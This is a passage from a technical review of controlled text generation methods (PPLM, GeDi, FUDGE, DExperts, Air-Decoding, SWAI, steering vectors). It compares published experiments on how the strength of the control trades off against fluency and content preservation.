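| FUDGE | classifier trained on fragments | weight on the log-probability | 1 for formality; λ = 4 for topics |
| DExperts | expert score minus anti-expert score | multiplier α | 2.0 for toxicity, 3.2 for sentiment |

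GeDi and DExperts both rely on a contrast, which helps to protect content. Their sentiment models were trained on film reviews, so both sides of the comparison raise the probability of words like "cinematic", and the effect largely cancels out. Without the contrast, film language displaces the original subject. When Krause and colleagues used their review-trained models directly to continue the openings of book chapters, raters thought that more than half of the results resembled film reviews. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their positive expert, used alone, tended to turn every text toward films.

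### What the original experiments found

The table compares unsteered and steered text. The PPLM rows show steering alone, without the extra step of generating ten samples and keeping those the classifier scores highest.

| Experiment | Attribute | Fluency or quality | Fit with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, seven topics | 11% → 47% on topic | 3.60 → 3.39 of 5 | not measured |
| PPLM, sentiment | 19% → 40% correct | 3.54 → 2.79 of 5 | not measured |
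| GeDi, business topic | 1.95 → 4.41 of 5 | 3.44 → 3.21 of 4 | not measured |
| GeDi, negative tone | positivity 3.18 → 1.98 of 5 | not measured | resemblance to a book: 4.18 → 4.02 of 5 |
| FUDGE, seven topics | 16% → 78% on topic | 4.11 → 4.30 of 5 | not measured |
| DExperts, positive sentiment | 50% → 94% positive | perplexity 29 → 46 | pairwise human choices |

The PPLM topic test used 20 short openings, such as "The issue focused on", with three samples for each opening and topic. Yang and Klein largely copied this design for FUDGE and used the same size of GPT-2 (345 million parameters). In their direct comparison, human raters marked 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's as on topic. Neither experiment could reveal much loss of content, because the openings contained so little.

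Both experiments also show that perplexity can be a misleading measure of fluency. PPLM's sentiment steering lowered human fluency ratings by three quarters of a point, while average perplexity stayed at about 42. Yang and Klein included a crude form of weighted decoding that adds a fixed amount to the score of every word in the topic list. Its text had lower perplexity than unsteered GPT-2's, 34 against 37, but raters gave it only 2.50 for fluency because it often just repeated the listed words.

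Krause and colleagues tested GeDi on a harder task, using a guide with 345 million weights to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. To test control of tone, they took 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long, and asked raters how positive and how book-like the continuations were. Rating resemblance to a book only partly checks content, because a continuation can read like a novel and still abandon the characters, but it did reveal some drift. A version of the guide with no extra training as a classifier gave the strongest negative tone, but 16% of its texts resembled film reviews, compared with 3% for unsteered GPT-2 XL. One of them begins with a woman called Tracy making coffee for visitors and ends as an online review with a date and a rating.

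The prompts for topic control were openings of news articles that often didn't match the requested topic. Relevance rose sharply for all four topics, and linguistic quality fell by 0.05 to 0.23 points on a four-point scale. A business text that followed badly from a sports opening would still have scored well on both measures.

In a third GeDi experiment, on toxic language, some samples stopped in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues suspect that the guide could not classify a text as harmless with high confidence until the text had ended, and so favored early endings. They fixed this by giving the guide a prior bias toward "non-toxic".

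Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. For toxicity, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to 13%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. For sentiment, they sorted prompts by whether GPT-2 continued them positively or negatively without steering. The prompts that always led to negative text are the most informative, because they conflict with the target sentiment. Steering made 36% of their continuations positive. In the opposite direction, steering made 64% of the continuations of positive prompts negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than to turn a negative one positive.

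Human raters compared pairs of continuations and chose the more topical one, meaning the one that was natural and relevant and followed logically from the prompt. DExperts beat every other system on topicality, including unsteered GPT-2, when the task was to continue negative prompts positively. In the opposite direction, GeDi nearly matched DExperts on sentiment but did much worse on topicality.

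The first of these results is surprising, because steering against the prompt should make it harder to stay on topic. I would not read it as evidence that steering improves fidelity. The continuations had at most 20 tokens, which left little room to drift off topic. Each comparison used only 60 pairs, and the same people judged sentiment, fluency and topicality together, so they may have rated a text they liked higher on all three.

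### Turning up the strength

*Plug and Play Language Models* shows one text for each step size from 0.0001 to 0.1, using the prompt "The potato" and a list of science words. Up to 0.005, the texts are ordinary descriptions of the plant. From 0.01 they mention researchers, genes and carbon dioxide, and at 0.04 a potato has "electron spin resonance". At 0.05 the text has a clause about potato chips, then repeats "experiment", one of the listed words, until it ends. At 0.1 the repetition starts almost immediately. The topic gets stronger gradually, but the text breaks down into repetition suddenly, although one sample per step size is too few to show exactly where this happens.

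Prompts that clashed with the topic needed two or three times the usual step size. The paper describes the results as fluent, sensible and faithful to both topic and prompt, which seems generous. A positive continuation of "The food is awful" ends by praising a rock musical. A text on the topic of space describes several kinds of seating space in a pizza restaurant, then repeats the word "space" with little else.

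Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and plotted sentiment against perplexity. The curve is smooth and begins to flatten near α = ±3.2, where a further loss of fluency brings a smaller gain in sentiment, so they chose that setting. They did not measure topicality along the curve.

In *Plug-and-Blend*, Lin and Riedl (2021) tested GeDi at total strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times its default. They used it to steer GPT-2 Large, which they had first fine-tuned on five-sentence stories about everyday life. They gave the model the first sentences of 100 stories it had not seen in training, and it wrote one more sentence for every pair of four news topics, with the strength split equally between the two. Average perplexity rose slowly and almost linearly up to twice the default strength, and faster beyond that.

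The perplexity values come from the story model itself, so they measure how far a sentence departs from the model's usual stories. Business vocabulary raises the value even in a sentence that follows well from the opening, while an ordinary sentence about the wrong thing may barely raise it. The bend in the curve at twice the default is therefore not a reliable limit for safe steering. In one example printed at that strength, the opening describes people gathering to protest against a court ruling. The next sentence is about a coach in a wheelchair who has gone to hospital when all the weight is on sports, and about a bank in default when it is all on business. Both drop the protest, although perplexity rises only gently up to this strength.

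Lin and Riedl suggest trying several control strengths and keeping the sentence that scores best on a measure suited to the task. Later methods such as CAT-PAW and Air-Decoding instead change how the control acts on individual tokens.

### Steering with a source text to preserve

Translation and rewriting show losses of content more directly than free continuation does. Liu and colleagues briefly tried rewriting by replacing GPT-2 with BART, a model that can reproduce its input, and steering it with the same sentiment experts. At α = 2, a review that praised the food and complained at length about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". BART took the review as input, but the experts received only the output written so far, so their signal did nothing to preserve the complaint about the staff. Liu and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and concluded that rewriting needed further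 innovation.

Yang and Klein used FUDGE to make translations of transcribed Spanish conversations more formal. Their classifier saw only the English output. They compared FUDGE with a two-stage system in which a fine-tuned model rewrites the finished translation. That system's output was almost always formal, but its BLEU score was less than half that of the plain translation. FUDGE made the translations slightly more formal and raised BLEU a little. Many of its changes only corrected capital letters or punctuation, though it also smoothed out some false starts.

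*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) replaced fixed weights with limits. A user might require that a formality classifier give the output a probability of at least 0.5 and that the output's meaning stay within a set distance of the source's. Among the texts that meet these limits, the method looks for the one with the highest probability under the main model.

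The method works on the whole sentence at once. Every position starts with equal probabilities for all words in the vocabulary, and 100 rounds of gradient descent adjust them. Each limit has its own weight, which grows while the text violates the limit and shrinks toward zero once the text satisfies it. The limits start loose and tighten between rounds 40 and 80, because in early trials the optimiser quickly satisfied strict limits by producing ungrammatical text.

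Kumar and colleagues argue that no fixed set of weights can replace this procedure. In their example, one of the two goals improved and the other stalled whichever weights they tried. The procedure is slow, taking 90 minutes for about 1,200 sentences, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE and at most 5 for ordinary beam search.

The table gives the attribute and content scores from both papers. Scores are comparable only within a task. For rewriting, the content score is the similarity to the input, measured with a model that the optimiser did not use. BERTScore compares a translation with its reference by meaning more than by exact wording.

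| Task | Steering | Formality | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | none | 0.45 | BLEU 17.0 |
| | FUDGE | 0.51 | BLEU 18.0 |
| | separate rewriting model | 0.96 | BLEU 7.9 |
| French to English | none | 0% | BLEU 42.1, BERTScore 0.932 |
| | FUDGE | 6% | BLEU 39.2, BERTScore 0.922 |
| | limit on formality | 30% | BLEU 37.5, BERTScore 0.913 |
| | limits on formality and meaning | 23% | BLEU 39.8, BERTScore 0.935 |
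| Informal to formal English | none | 78% | similarity 0.69 |
| | FUDGE | 85% | similarity 0.71 |
| | limit on formality | 93% | similarity 0.67 |
| | limits on formality and meaning | 92% | similarity 0.71 |

FUDGE raises BLEU in the Spanish test and lowers it in the French one, probably in large part because of the reference translations. For Spanish, Yang and Klein used references that other researchers had rewritten to be more fluent, and hence more formal, so steering toward formality also moved the output toward the references. The French test set came from film subtitles with informal references, so formal wording moved the output away from them.

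BERTScore is therefore the better guide in the French test. With only a limit on formality, it fell from 0.932 to 0.913, so the output probably lost some meaning as well as some wording. Adding the limit on meaning raised it to 0.935 but lost 7 of the 30 points of formality. In the rewriting task, adding the limit on meaning lowered formality by only one point. Similarity ended slightly above that of the unsteered system, which was already losing content because it worked from a paraphrase of the input.

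Two annotators also ranked 100 French translations by faithfulness and formality. They preferred the steered version about twice as often as the unsteered one, but the published result combines the two criteria, so it doesn't show whether steering preserved the meaning.

Formality suits this approach because one can usually make a sentence more formal without changing what it says. Kumar and colleagues deliberately excluded sentiment reversal. Turning a one-star review into a five-star review means removing content such as a complaint about rude staff, so any text that satisfies the sentiment limit violates the similarity limit.

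*Mix and Match* (2022) returns to fixed weights but gives the source a weight of its own. It assigns every possible sentence an energy E and makes its probability proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy sentences are likely. For rewriting, the survey *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives the energy as

E = E_mlm + α · E_disc + β · E_hamm + γ · E_fuzzy

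The first term measures how natural the sentence is according to a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. E_disc comes from the attribute classifier, or discriminator. The last two terms grow as the sentence departs from the source. E_hamm is based on Hamming distance, the number of positions where the words differ, and E_fuzzy is a looser comparison. The method drops both terms when continuing a prompt.

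The ratio of α to β determines how many changed words a gain in the classifier's probability can offset. If E_disc is the negative logarithm of that probability, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the energy by 2.2α, while each changed word adds β. With both weights at 1, and ignoring the other terms, the gain offsets two changed words. Raising α to 3 increases that to six. The Hamming term protects the wording of the source, but it adds the same amount for replacing "rude" with "lovely" as for replacing "a" with "the". A rewrite that changes one crucial word therefore incurs only a small penalty unless the fuzzy term adds to it.

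### Why the settings do not transfer

A strength sweep gives a curve for one model and one classifier on one set of prompts. Two later teams retuned PPLM for larger versions of GPT-2, which gives an unusually direct check on whether a number from such a curve holds elsewhere. The original step size for sentiment was 0.03, and the science texts collapsed at 0.05. For sentiment on GPT-2 XL, Krause and colleagues tried values from 0.04 to 0.35 and found the best balance at 0.25. For toxicity on GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues settled on 0.20. Both values are at least four times the step size at which the science texts collapsed. Both teams also retrained the classifiers, which may account for part of the difference.

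Liu and colleagues reused the toxicity settings for sentiment because a second search would have taken too long. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation, compared with a tenth of a second for GPT-2 alone. With these settings, PPLM's average perplexity was 142 for positive steering and 182 for negative, compared with 29 without steering. A few extremely improbable texts caused most of the rise. In the original experiment, sentiment steering had hardly changed perplexity.

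Similar caution applies to GeDi's exponent of 30. In Krause and colleagues' toxicity test, human ratings of linguistic quality did not fall. With the same exponent on GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues saw perplexity rise from 25 to 60. These results don't contradict each other, because the measures differ and Liu and colleagues sampled tokens while Krause and colleagues used greedy search. But neither result shows that an exponent of 30 is safe in general.

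Methods can still be compared without a common scale of strength, by looking at how much of the attribute each achieves for the same loss of content. In the French test, the version with both limits beats FUDGE on formality, BLEU and BERTScore. However, FUDGE ran only at its recommended setting. A higher weight would presumably have produced more than 6% formal translations, but the experiment does not show how much meaning would have been lost.

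## Experiments that change where and when the control acts

PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts all apply one fixed weight at every token, whether the next word is "the" or the subject of the sentence. Several later papers attribute the loss of quality more to this uniformity than to the size of the weight. On their account, a strong push toward military language does little harm where a military word would fit but ruins the sentence elsewhere. If that is right, a system that varied the weight from token to token could steer harder with little loss of quality. A fair test would keep the total push constant, change only its timing, and check content as well as fluency, but few experiments do all three.

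### A regulator for each position

*Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the argument with an example in which PPLM steers GPT-2 toward military topics from the opening "The potato". At a strength of 0.03, the text describes a popular vegetable. At 0.06, it describes an army attacking the potato plant. At 0.09, it calls the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon degenerates into "war war for war". After "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely next tokens without steering included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", but PPLM had moved "war" to the top of the list.

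CAT-PAW adds a *regulator* that rescales the control at every step. The simpler version adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to a list of attribute words, divides the sum by a threshold, and multiplies the control strength by the result. For PPLM and the military topic, the threshold is 1%, so a total probability of 0.2% cuts the control to a fifth and 3% triples it. With the regulator on, the sample calls the potato one of the world's "first major crops", and military words appear only after "British", where "army" or "navy" is already likely under unsteered GPT-2. The sample breaks off in a sentence about the British navy, so it may have been about to drift off topic even with the regulator.

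For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words. When GPT-2 is about to write "awful" after "The fruit tastes", the regulator strengthens the control so that the model can choose a positive word instead. A second version replaces the list with a small trained layer that predicts how relevant the next token will be to the attribute. This version generally reduced the trade-off less than the word list did, and Gu and colleagues suspect that noise in its training labels is why.

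They tested both versions on GPT-2 medium (345 million weights) with two openings that resist a positive continuation, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Each system wrote 50 continuations of 50 tokens per opening at a range of strengths. They used a classifier to estimate how positive the texts were and the original GPT to measure their perplexity. The slope of a straight line through the results shows how much perplexity rises with positivity. A slope of 136.7 means that perplexity rises by about 13.7 points for each extra ten percentage points of positivity.

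The table compares each system with and without the word-list regulator. Positivity and perplexity are averages over all the strengths tested.

| Method | Slope | Average positivity | Average perplexity | Perplexity without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 → 56.8 | 47.6% → 47.2% | 40.7 → 28.3 | 21.8 |
| GeDi | 82.2 → 36.5 | 50.3% → 52.1% | 51.1 → 49.5 | 45.6 |
| DExperts | 64.5 → 29.8 | 51.5% → 54.2% | 56.8 → 56.1 | 45.6 |
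| FUDGE | 72.5 → 17.7 | 43.6% → 46.6% | 64.3 → 62.9 | 58.0 |

All four slopes fall by more than half, which is good evidence that timing matters. The averages are less impressive, because only PPLM's perplexity drops substantially, while the other three systems gain two or three points of positivity at almost the same perplexity. The slope also depends on which part of the curve the line is fitted to, and Gu and colleagues fit it only to a "smooth interval".

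The regulator helps most when the prompt and the attribute conflict. It cut FUDGE's slope by 76% on the two difficult openings, but by only 32% on 15 neutral ones, such as "The lake" and "The book". For DExperts, the cuts were 54% and 34%. The idea predicts this pattern, because a text about a lake has fewer places where a cheerful word would be wrong.

The largest improvement came in a test on toxic language, where the regulator acts only when GPT-2 is about to write an offensive word. The magnitude of PPLM's slope fell from 100.4 to 7.5, and its average perplexity fell from 30.6 to 21.9, close to the unsteered 19.6. Removing insults requires changes at only a few positions, so a system that leaves the rest alone loses little. Military topics were harder because words such as "tank" and "company" also have everyday meanings, and the regulator sometimes treated "company" as a military term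 when it meant a business.

The regulator strengthens the control at some positions and weakens it at others, so it can change the total strength of the control as well as its timing. This weakens the case for timing as the cause. Gu and colleagues did not try the same adjustments at random positions, which would have separated the two effects. The perplexity measure also favours their system. A regulator that puts attribute words where GPT-2 already gives them high probability will tend to produce text with low perplexity under GPT, a closely related model, whether or not the text follows from its opening.

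Human raters judged attribute strength and fluency but not whether the text kept to its prompt. The samples suggest that content sometimes improved. A PPLM text about the dead dog becomes a story about a wonderful surprise gift without the regulator, but with it the text is about mourning a "wonderful, energetic and loving dog". In another regulated text, from FUDGE, the dog dies in "a beautiful, easy-going way", which is on topic but makes little sense.

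### Attribute collapse

*Air-Decoding* (2023) uses the term *attribute collapse* for a rapid loss of fluency once the control strength passes a critical value. Its examples include a GeDi story that repeats "Graceland blues" and a DExperts book review that consists largely of variations on "waste of time". It attributes the collapse to the control signal itself, because classifiers give far too much weight to words that carry the attribute and too little to the ordinary words that a sentence needs.

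The system uses two copies of GPT-2, each with its own trained *prefix*. A prefix is a short series of numbers placed before the text that changes what the model writes without changing its weights. One prefix was trained on 5,000 positive film reviews and the other on 5,000 negative ones. Like GeDi, the system uses Bayes' rule to convert the two models' predictions into a probability that the text is positive.

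The paper works through the first word after "The painting":

| Next word | Positive model | Negative model | Original weight | Reconstructed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.46 |

The original weight is the positive model's probability divided by the sum of both models' probabilities, so "good" gets 0.10 / 0.11. "The painting good" is ungrammatical, but the classifier gives it a higher weight than "The painting of". *Reconstruction* first replaces every probability p with −1/ln(p), which squeezes the values into a narrower range, and then computes the weights as before.

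Suppose the base model gives "of" 100 times the probability of "good". Each unit of control strength multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by 0.909 / 0.375, or about 2.4, so "good" overtakes "of" at a strength of about 5.2. After reconstruction, the factor is only 1.45, and "good" overtakes "of" at about 12.4. For these two words, reconstruction has the same effect as lowering the strength.

Reconstruction affects rare words differently. A word with a probability of one in a million under the positive model and one in a hundred million under the negative one has an original weight of 0.99, which puts it ahead of "good", but a reconstructed weight of 0.57, which puts it well behind. This could explain why collapsed texts are full of unusual, strongly marked words, such as the GeDi sample that ends with "enchanting enchanting", and why reconstruction prevents such texts. The paper leaves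 the fundamental reason for the method's success to future research.

The example is also more extreme than most real cases can be. Air-Decoding uses a strength of 140 for sentiment. At that strength, even the reconstructed weights in the example would favour "good" over "of" by a factor of more than a billion billion. Air-Decoding's output begins sensibly ("The movie The Matrix is one of my all time favorite movies"), so the two prefix models' probabilities presumably differ much less for most words than they do in the example.

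Comparing the system with and without reconstruction supports the diagnosis better than the example does. Both versions reached high accuracy at high strength, but only the version without reconstruction lost fluency as the strength rose. The researchers then took the 200 most probable next tokens under the steered distribution and counted how many were also among the top 200 for both the base model and the attribute classifier. At high strength, the count was about 20 with reconstruction and about two without it, so the system with reconstruction still has words to choose from that suit both the sentence and the sentiment.

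Unlike Gu and colleagues, this team had people judge content. Three annotators scored 100 texts per task for topicality, or how well the text fits the prompt. The table gives the sentiment results, all with GPT-2 medium as the base model. In prefix-tuning, the prefix model generates the text itself.

| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Human fluency | Human topicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 62.2% | 38.5 | 3.52 | 2.81 |
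| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 | 3.24 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 | 3.47 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 | 3.85 |

GeDi's perplexity is more than three times that of DExperts, yet their topicality scores are nearly equal. Prefix-tuning has lower perplexity than either and the worst topicality of all. Perplexity would therefore have been a poor substitute for human ratings of topicality here. Using the larger GPT-2 Large as the base model lowered Air-Decoding's perplexity further, to 18.6, but its topicality also fell, from 3.85 to 3.73.

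Air-Decoding leads on every measure in the table, including content, but the comparison has weaknesses. GeDi ran at an exponent of 160, against 30 in most of its original experiments, so that setting may have caused some of its collapse. Annotators didn't rate unsteered GPT-2, so we can't tell from the scores whether Air-Decoding's texts fit their prompts as well as unsteered ones do. The prompts were again as short as "The book". In the published scoring guide, the description of a topicality score of 5 repeats the one for fluency. This may be a printing error, and GeDi's low fluency and fair topicality scores suggest that the annotators distinguished the two, but there is still some doubt about what the highest scores mean.

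### Steering where the model is unsure

A word list or a reconstructed classifier decides where control belongs by looking at attribute words. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, look at the model's uncertainty. They measure it by entropy, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. Their system gives the language model and the classifier each an exponent:

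α = 1 + 1 / (1 + entropy)

When the language model is certain, its exponent approaches 2 and its preference has more weight. At an entropy of 4, the exponent is 1.2. The classifier's exponent follows the same rule and is multiplied by the usual control strength λ. The experiments used greedy search, so only the ratio of the two exponents affects which word is chosen. The effective strength therefore stays between half and twice λ, a much gentler adjustment than CAT-PAW's.

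Shin and colleagues steered replies in everyday conversations toward an emotion, such as happiness, or a type of speech act, such as a question. To compare systems fairly, they tuned each one until its automatic grammar score matched the unsteered model's, then compared accuracy. With DialoGPT, a small chat model with 176 million weights, the adjustment raised accuracy on emotion from 77.0% to 81.0% for FUDGE and from 79.9% to 82.8% for Director, which builds its classifier into the language model. With Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, Director gained only 0.2 points on the same conversations and 2.7 points on a second set about bookings and travel.

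Steering mainly at uncertain positions should help preserve grammar. In DialoGPT, the average entropy is 3.0 for prepositions, 4.8 for nouns and 5.0 for adjectives, so the control is weaker on the words that give a sentence its structure. But nouns, verbs and adjectives also determine what the sentence is about. After the "because" in the footbridge prompt, entropy may be high because many reasons are possible. An entropy rule would then apply the control at full strength, at a point where the text could drift away from the footbridge.

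There is a hint of this problem in the results of Shin and colleagues, who report ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a reply shares with the human reply. On the booking conversations, unsteered Llama 2 scored 9.8. Steering toward an emotion and a speech act together lowered the score to 6.8, or 6.7 with the entropy rule, although the grammar score hardly changed. ROUGE is as crude a guide to free conversation as BLEU, and in the same test with DialoGPT it rose slightly. Even so, a similar grammar score doesn't guarantee that the content has stayed the same.

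Human ratings were more favourable. Three evaluators scored how "sensible" Director's replies were, meaning grammatical and coherent with the conversation. The entropy rule raised the average from 2.75 to 3.15 out of 5 for emotion and from 2.78 to 3.36 for speech acts. Since the automatic grammar scores were nearly identical, better fit with the conversation probably explains much of the gain. The evaluators saw only ten contexts for each emotion or speech act, and the study reports no ratings for unsteered replies.

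### Looking ahead, and staying among likely words

A system may also apply control in the wrong place because it misjudges how a sentence will continue. For example, it may penalize the mention of rust in the footbridge before the text can reach the quick repair. TRACE tries to avoid this by using its hidden Markov model to predict what could come next. Weng and colleagues tested it with the DExperts toxicity set-up, again on GPT-2 Large. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 25% to 3%, compared with 13% for DExperts, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-weight model from 2024, the chance fell from 23% to 2% and perplexity rose from 15.8 to 17.7.

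TRACE achieved this although its word-by-word classifier is cruder than the neural networks in GeDi and FUDGE, which supports the view that judging the text still to come well matters more than judging the words so far with subtlety. But avoiding toxicity is an easy test of content fidelity, because most continuations need no change.

The same study also had models answer questions as 76 different characters, a task where the attribute does compete with the subject. When Gemma-2B is steered toward the god Thor and asked how it defines freedom, it mentions freedom "in the eyes of a God" and then starts to introduce Loki, the Norse god of mischief. A classifier that scores words one by one will give a high score to the name "Odin" whatever the question was. With written instructions and example answers instead of steering, the model stays with freedom but sounds much less like Thor. Weng and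 colleagues measured only how well the answers matched the character, and by that measure TRACE running on GPT-2 Large beat simple instructions for the great majority of the 76.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, which protects the context in a blunter way. At each step, SWAI considers only the model's 100 most likely tokens, uses a table made in advance from labelled texts to pick the 50 most typical of the target style, and adds 1.5 to their scores. This multiplies each favoured token's odds against any unfavoured one by a fixed factor of about 4.5. If the base model preferred "of" to "good" by 100 to 1 and only "good" were favoured, "of" would still lead by about 22 to 1.

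An and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. GPT-4o judged 84.5% of the SWAI texts to be at the intended level, compared with 37.1% for instructions alone, and perplexity was lower, at 8.9 against 12.0. For politeness, SWAI raised accuracy from 56.7% to 77.2%, but also raised perplexity from 18.6 to 25.9. The baseline is weak because these base models were not trained to follow instructions, and its 37.1% accuracy on reading level is barely above the one in three expected from guessing.

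In one part of the study, An and colleagues held the strength constant and shuffled the table so that the same bonus went to arbitrary tokens. Accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they steered toward elementary texts with the table for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The style therefore depends on which tokens get the bonus, not just on its size. They measured only the effect on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether favoring badly chosen tokens also loses more content.

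The task was to rewrite an article without changing its meaning, but the study reports no score for how well meaning was preserved. Such a score would be useful because steering with SWAI's table pushes text toward certain subjects as well as a certain style. The words the table associates most with harmless text include "government", "company", "season" and "percent", which suggest news reports rather than just politeness. For elementary reading, the words include "money", "million" and "dangerous". Three sample texts on the topic "Amazon" are consistent with this shift in subject. The elementary one is about saving the rainforest, the intermediate one discusses how a company took over the word, and the advanced one sets environmentalists against capitalists. Without unsteered texts for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from SWAI.

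### Whether stronger control still costs fluency

With better placement, the same amount of control harms text quality less, but increasing the strength still lowers quality in nearly every sweep. Gu and colleagues' slopes got smaller but did not reach zero, and *Air-Decoding* notes that their regulator works poorly under intense control. Shin and colleagues found a trade-off between grammar and accuracy in all their sweeps, though the entropy rule gave higher accuracy at the same grammar score. TRACE uses a multiplier to sharpen the estimated probability of the attribute, and raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.8 steadily lowers toxicity and raises perplexity.

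Too much strength can even weaken control of the attribute. SWAI's accuracy on reading level was 65% with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 84.5% with 1.5, and declined at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to less coherent text that no longer clearly fits any reading level. They did not measure coherence in that sweep, but the explanation is plausible.

Air-Decoding comes closest to removing the trade-off. With reconstruction, perplexity stayed within a stable range up to the method's working strength of 140. But the text became less varied, with Distinct-2 falling from 0.61 at a strength of 10 to 0.55 at 140, because strong control concentrates probability on fewer words. Perplexity did rise with strength when each prefix was trained on fewer than 500 reviews, even with reconstruction. None of the paper's sweeps measure topicality, so the stable perplexity doesn't show whether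 the text stayed relevant to the prompt.

### The same average strength at different times

The clearest test of timing uses a different kind of language model, the 8-billion-weight *diffusion language model* LLaDA (2025). LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a number of steps, beginning with the tokens it is most certain of. At every step, classifier-free guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the model's predictions. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) kept the model frozen and varied the amount of exaggeration, called the guidance scale, from step to step.

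Zhou and Van de Cruys had LLaDA reverse the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews while keeping the content. In some runs the scale stayed at 1.5. In others it rose steadily from 0 to 3 or fell from 3 to 0, so all three schedules averaged 1.5. For a fourth, *learned* schedule, a small network chose a scale for each stage of writing and was rewarded based on the finished text's sentiment, perplexity and similarity to the source. Its choices were then averaged into one schedule per task. The table gives the results with 60 steps. Similarity compares the meaning of the output with that of the source review and has a maximum of 100.

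| Direction | Guidance | Sentiment reversed | Similarity to source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | constant | 99.0% | 66.8 | 184.7 |
| | rising | 98.6% | 74.6 | 345.9 |
| | falling | 98.4% | 59.9 | 164.9 |
| | learned | 99.4% | 67.2 | 145.2 |
| Negative to positive | constant | 32.8% | 68.7 | 137.2 |
| | rising | 38.0% | 71.9 | 301.3 |
| | falling | 27.0% | 62.9 | 98.7 |
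| | learned | 40.2% | 75.9 | 110.1 |

When positive text is changed to negative, the rising and falling schedules have the same average strength and reverse the sentiment equally often. The rising schedule, which guides more strongly late in generation, scores almost 15 points higher on similarity to the source, but its perplexity is more than twice as high. Timing alone can therefore change both content preservation and fluency a great deal, improving one while worsening the other. Choosing a schedule by perplexity alone would select the one that preserves the least of the source.

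Part of the gap may come from wording. Given "the pepper steak is another good one", the rising schedule produced "the pepper steak is not another good one", and the falling schedule produced "pepper steak is another bad one". Both outputs keep the subject and reverse the sentiment, but the first reuses more of the source's wording. The guidance also differs from an ordinary control signal because it exaggerates the influence of the whole prompt, which contains both the source review and the instruction to change its sentiment. Stronger guidance can therefore preserve content as well as displace it.

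The learned schedule beats constant guidance on all three measures in both directions. It also did so when LLaDA had to shorten sentences to between 40% and 80% of their original length, raising success from 76.0% to 92.8% and similarity from 90.4 to 91.8, and lowering perplexity from 302 to 206. The schedule therefore improves content and fluency together over a baseline at its best fixed strength, which none of the other remedies has been shown to do.

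The results depend on the weights in the reward. For the change from positive to negative, the reward gave fluency a weight of 60% and content only 10%. With 30 writing steps instead of 60, the learned schedule cut perplexity from 196.2 to 116.6, while similarity to the source fell from 63.9 to 59.5. When Zhou and Van de Cruys changed the balance between attribute and fluency in the reward, more control again came with higher perplexity in each task. They did not test whether a larger weight on content would preserve more of the source.

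## Experiments with steering vectors inside the network

Most of the methods described so far adjust the scores of individual tokens. A steering vector acts earlier, on the internal numbers the network uses to compute those scores. It can therefore shift something as diffuse as a personality, which no word list could capture, but it can also shift things the user didn't mean to change.

### Making and adding a vector

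Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it twice. First, the layer's *attention heads*, which work in parallel, bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for the possible next tokens.

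In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) make their vectors in a common way. They use five pairs of instructions, one asking for a trait such as malice and the other for its opposite, and have the model answer 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 responses. At one chosen layer, they average the residual stream over all the tokens of each response, then take the difference between the two groups' means, as AxBench does. They add this difference, multiplied by a coefficient, at the same layer for every new token. A positive coefficient induces the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

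The steering vector has to be added throughout the text. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, added a vector at a single token and found that little of the shift in the internal activations carried over to the next token.

Coefficients again have no common scale. Morise's coefficients reach 300 on one model. Those in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* never exceed 1, because each one is the size of the steering vector as a fraction of the norm of the activation vector it is added to.

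### How unrelated content gets into the push

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to the attribute. Suppose one number in the residual stream tracks cheerfulness and another tracks films. If the cheerful examples average 3 and 2 on these numbers and the neutral ones average 1 and 0, the vector is (2, 2). Adding it with a coefficient of 3 raises both numbers by 6, which pushes the model toward films as strongly as toward cheerfulness.

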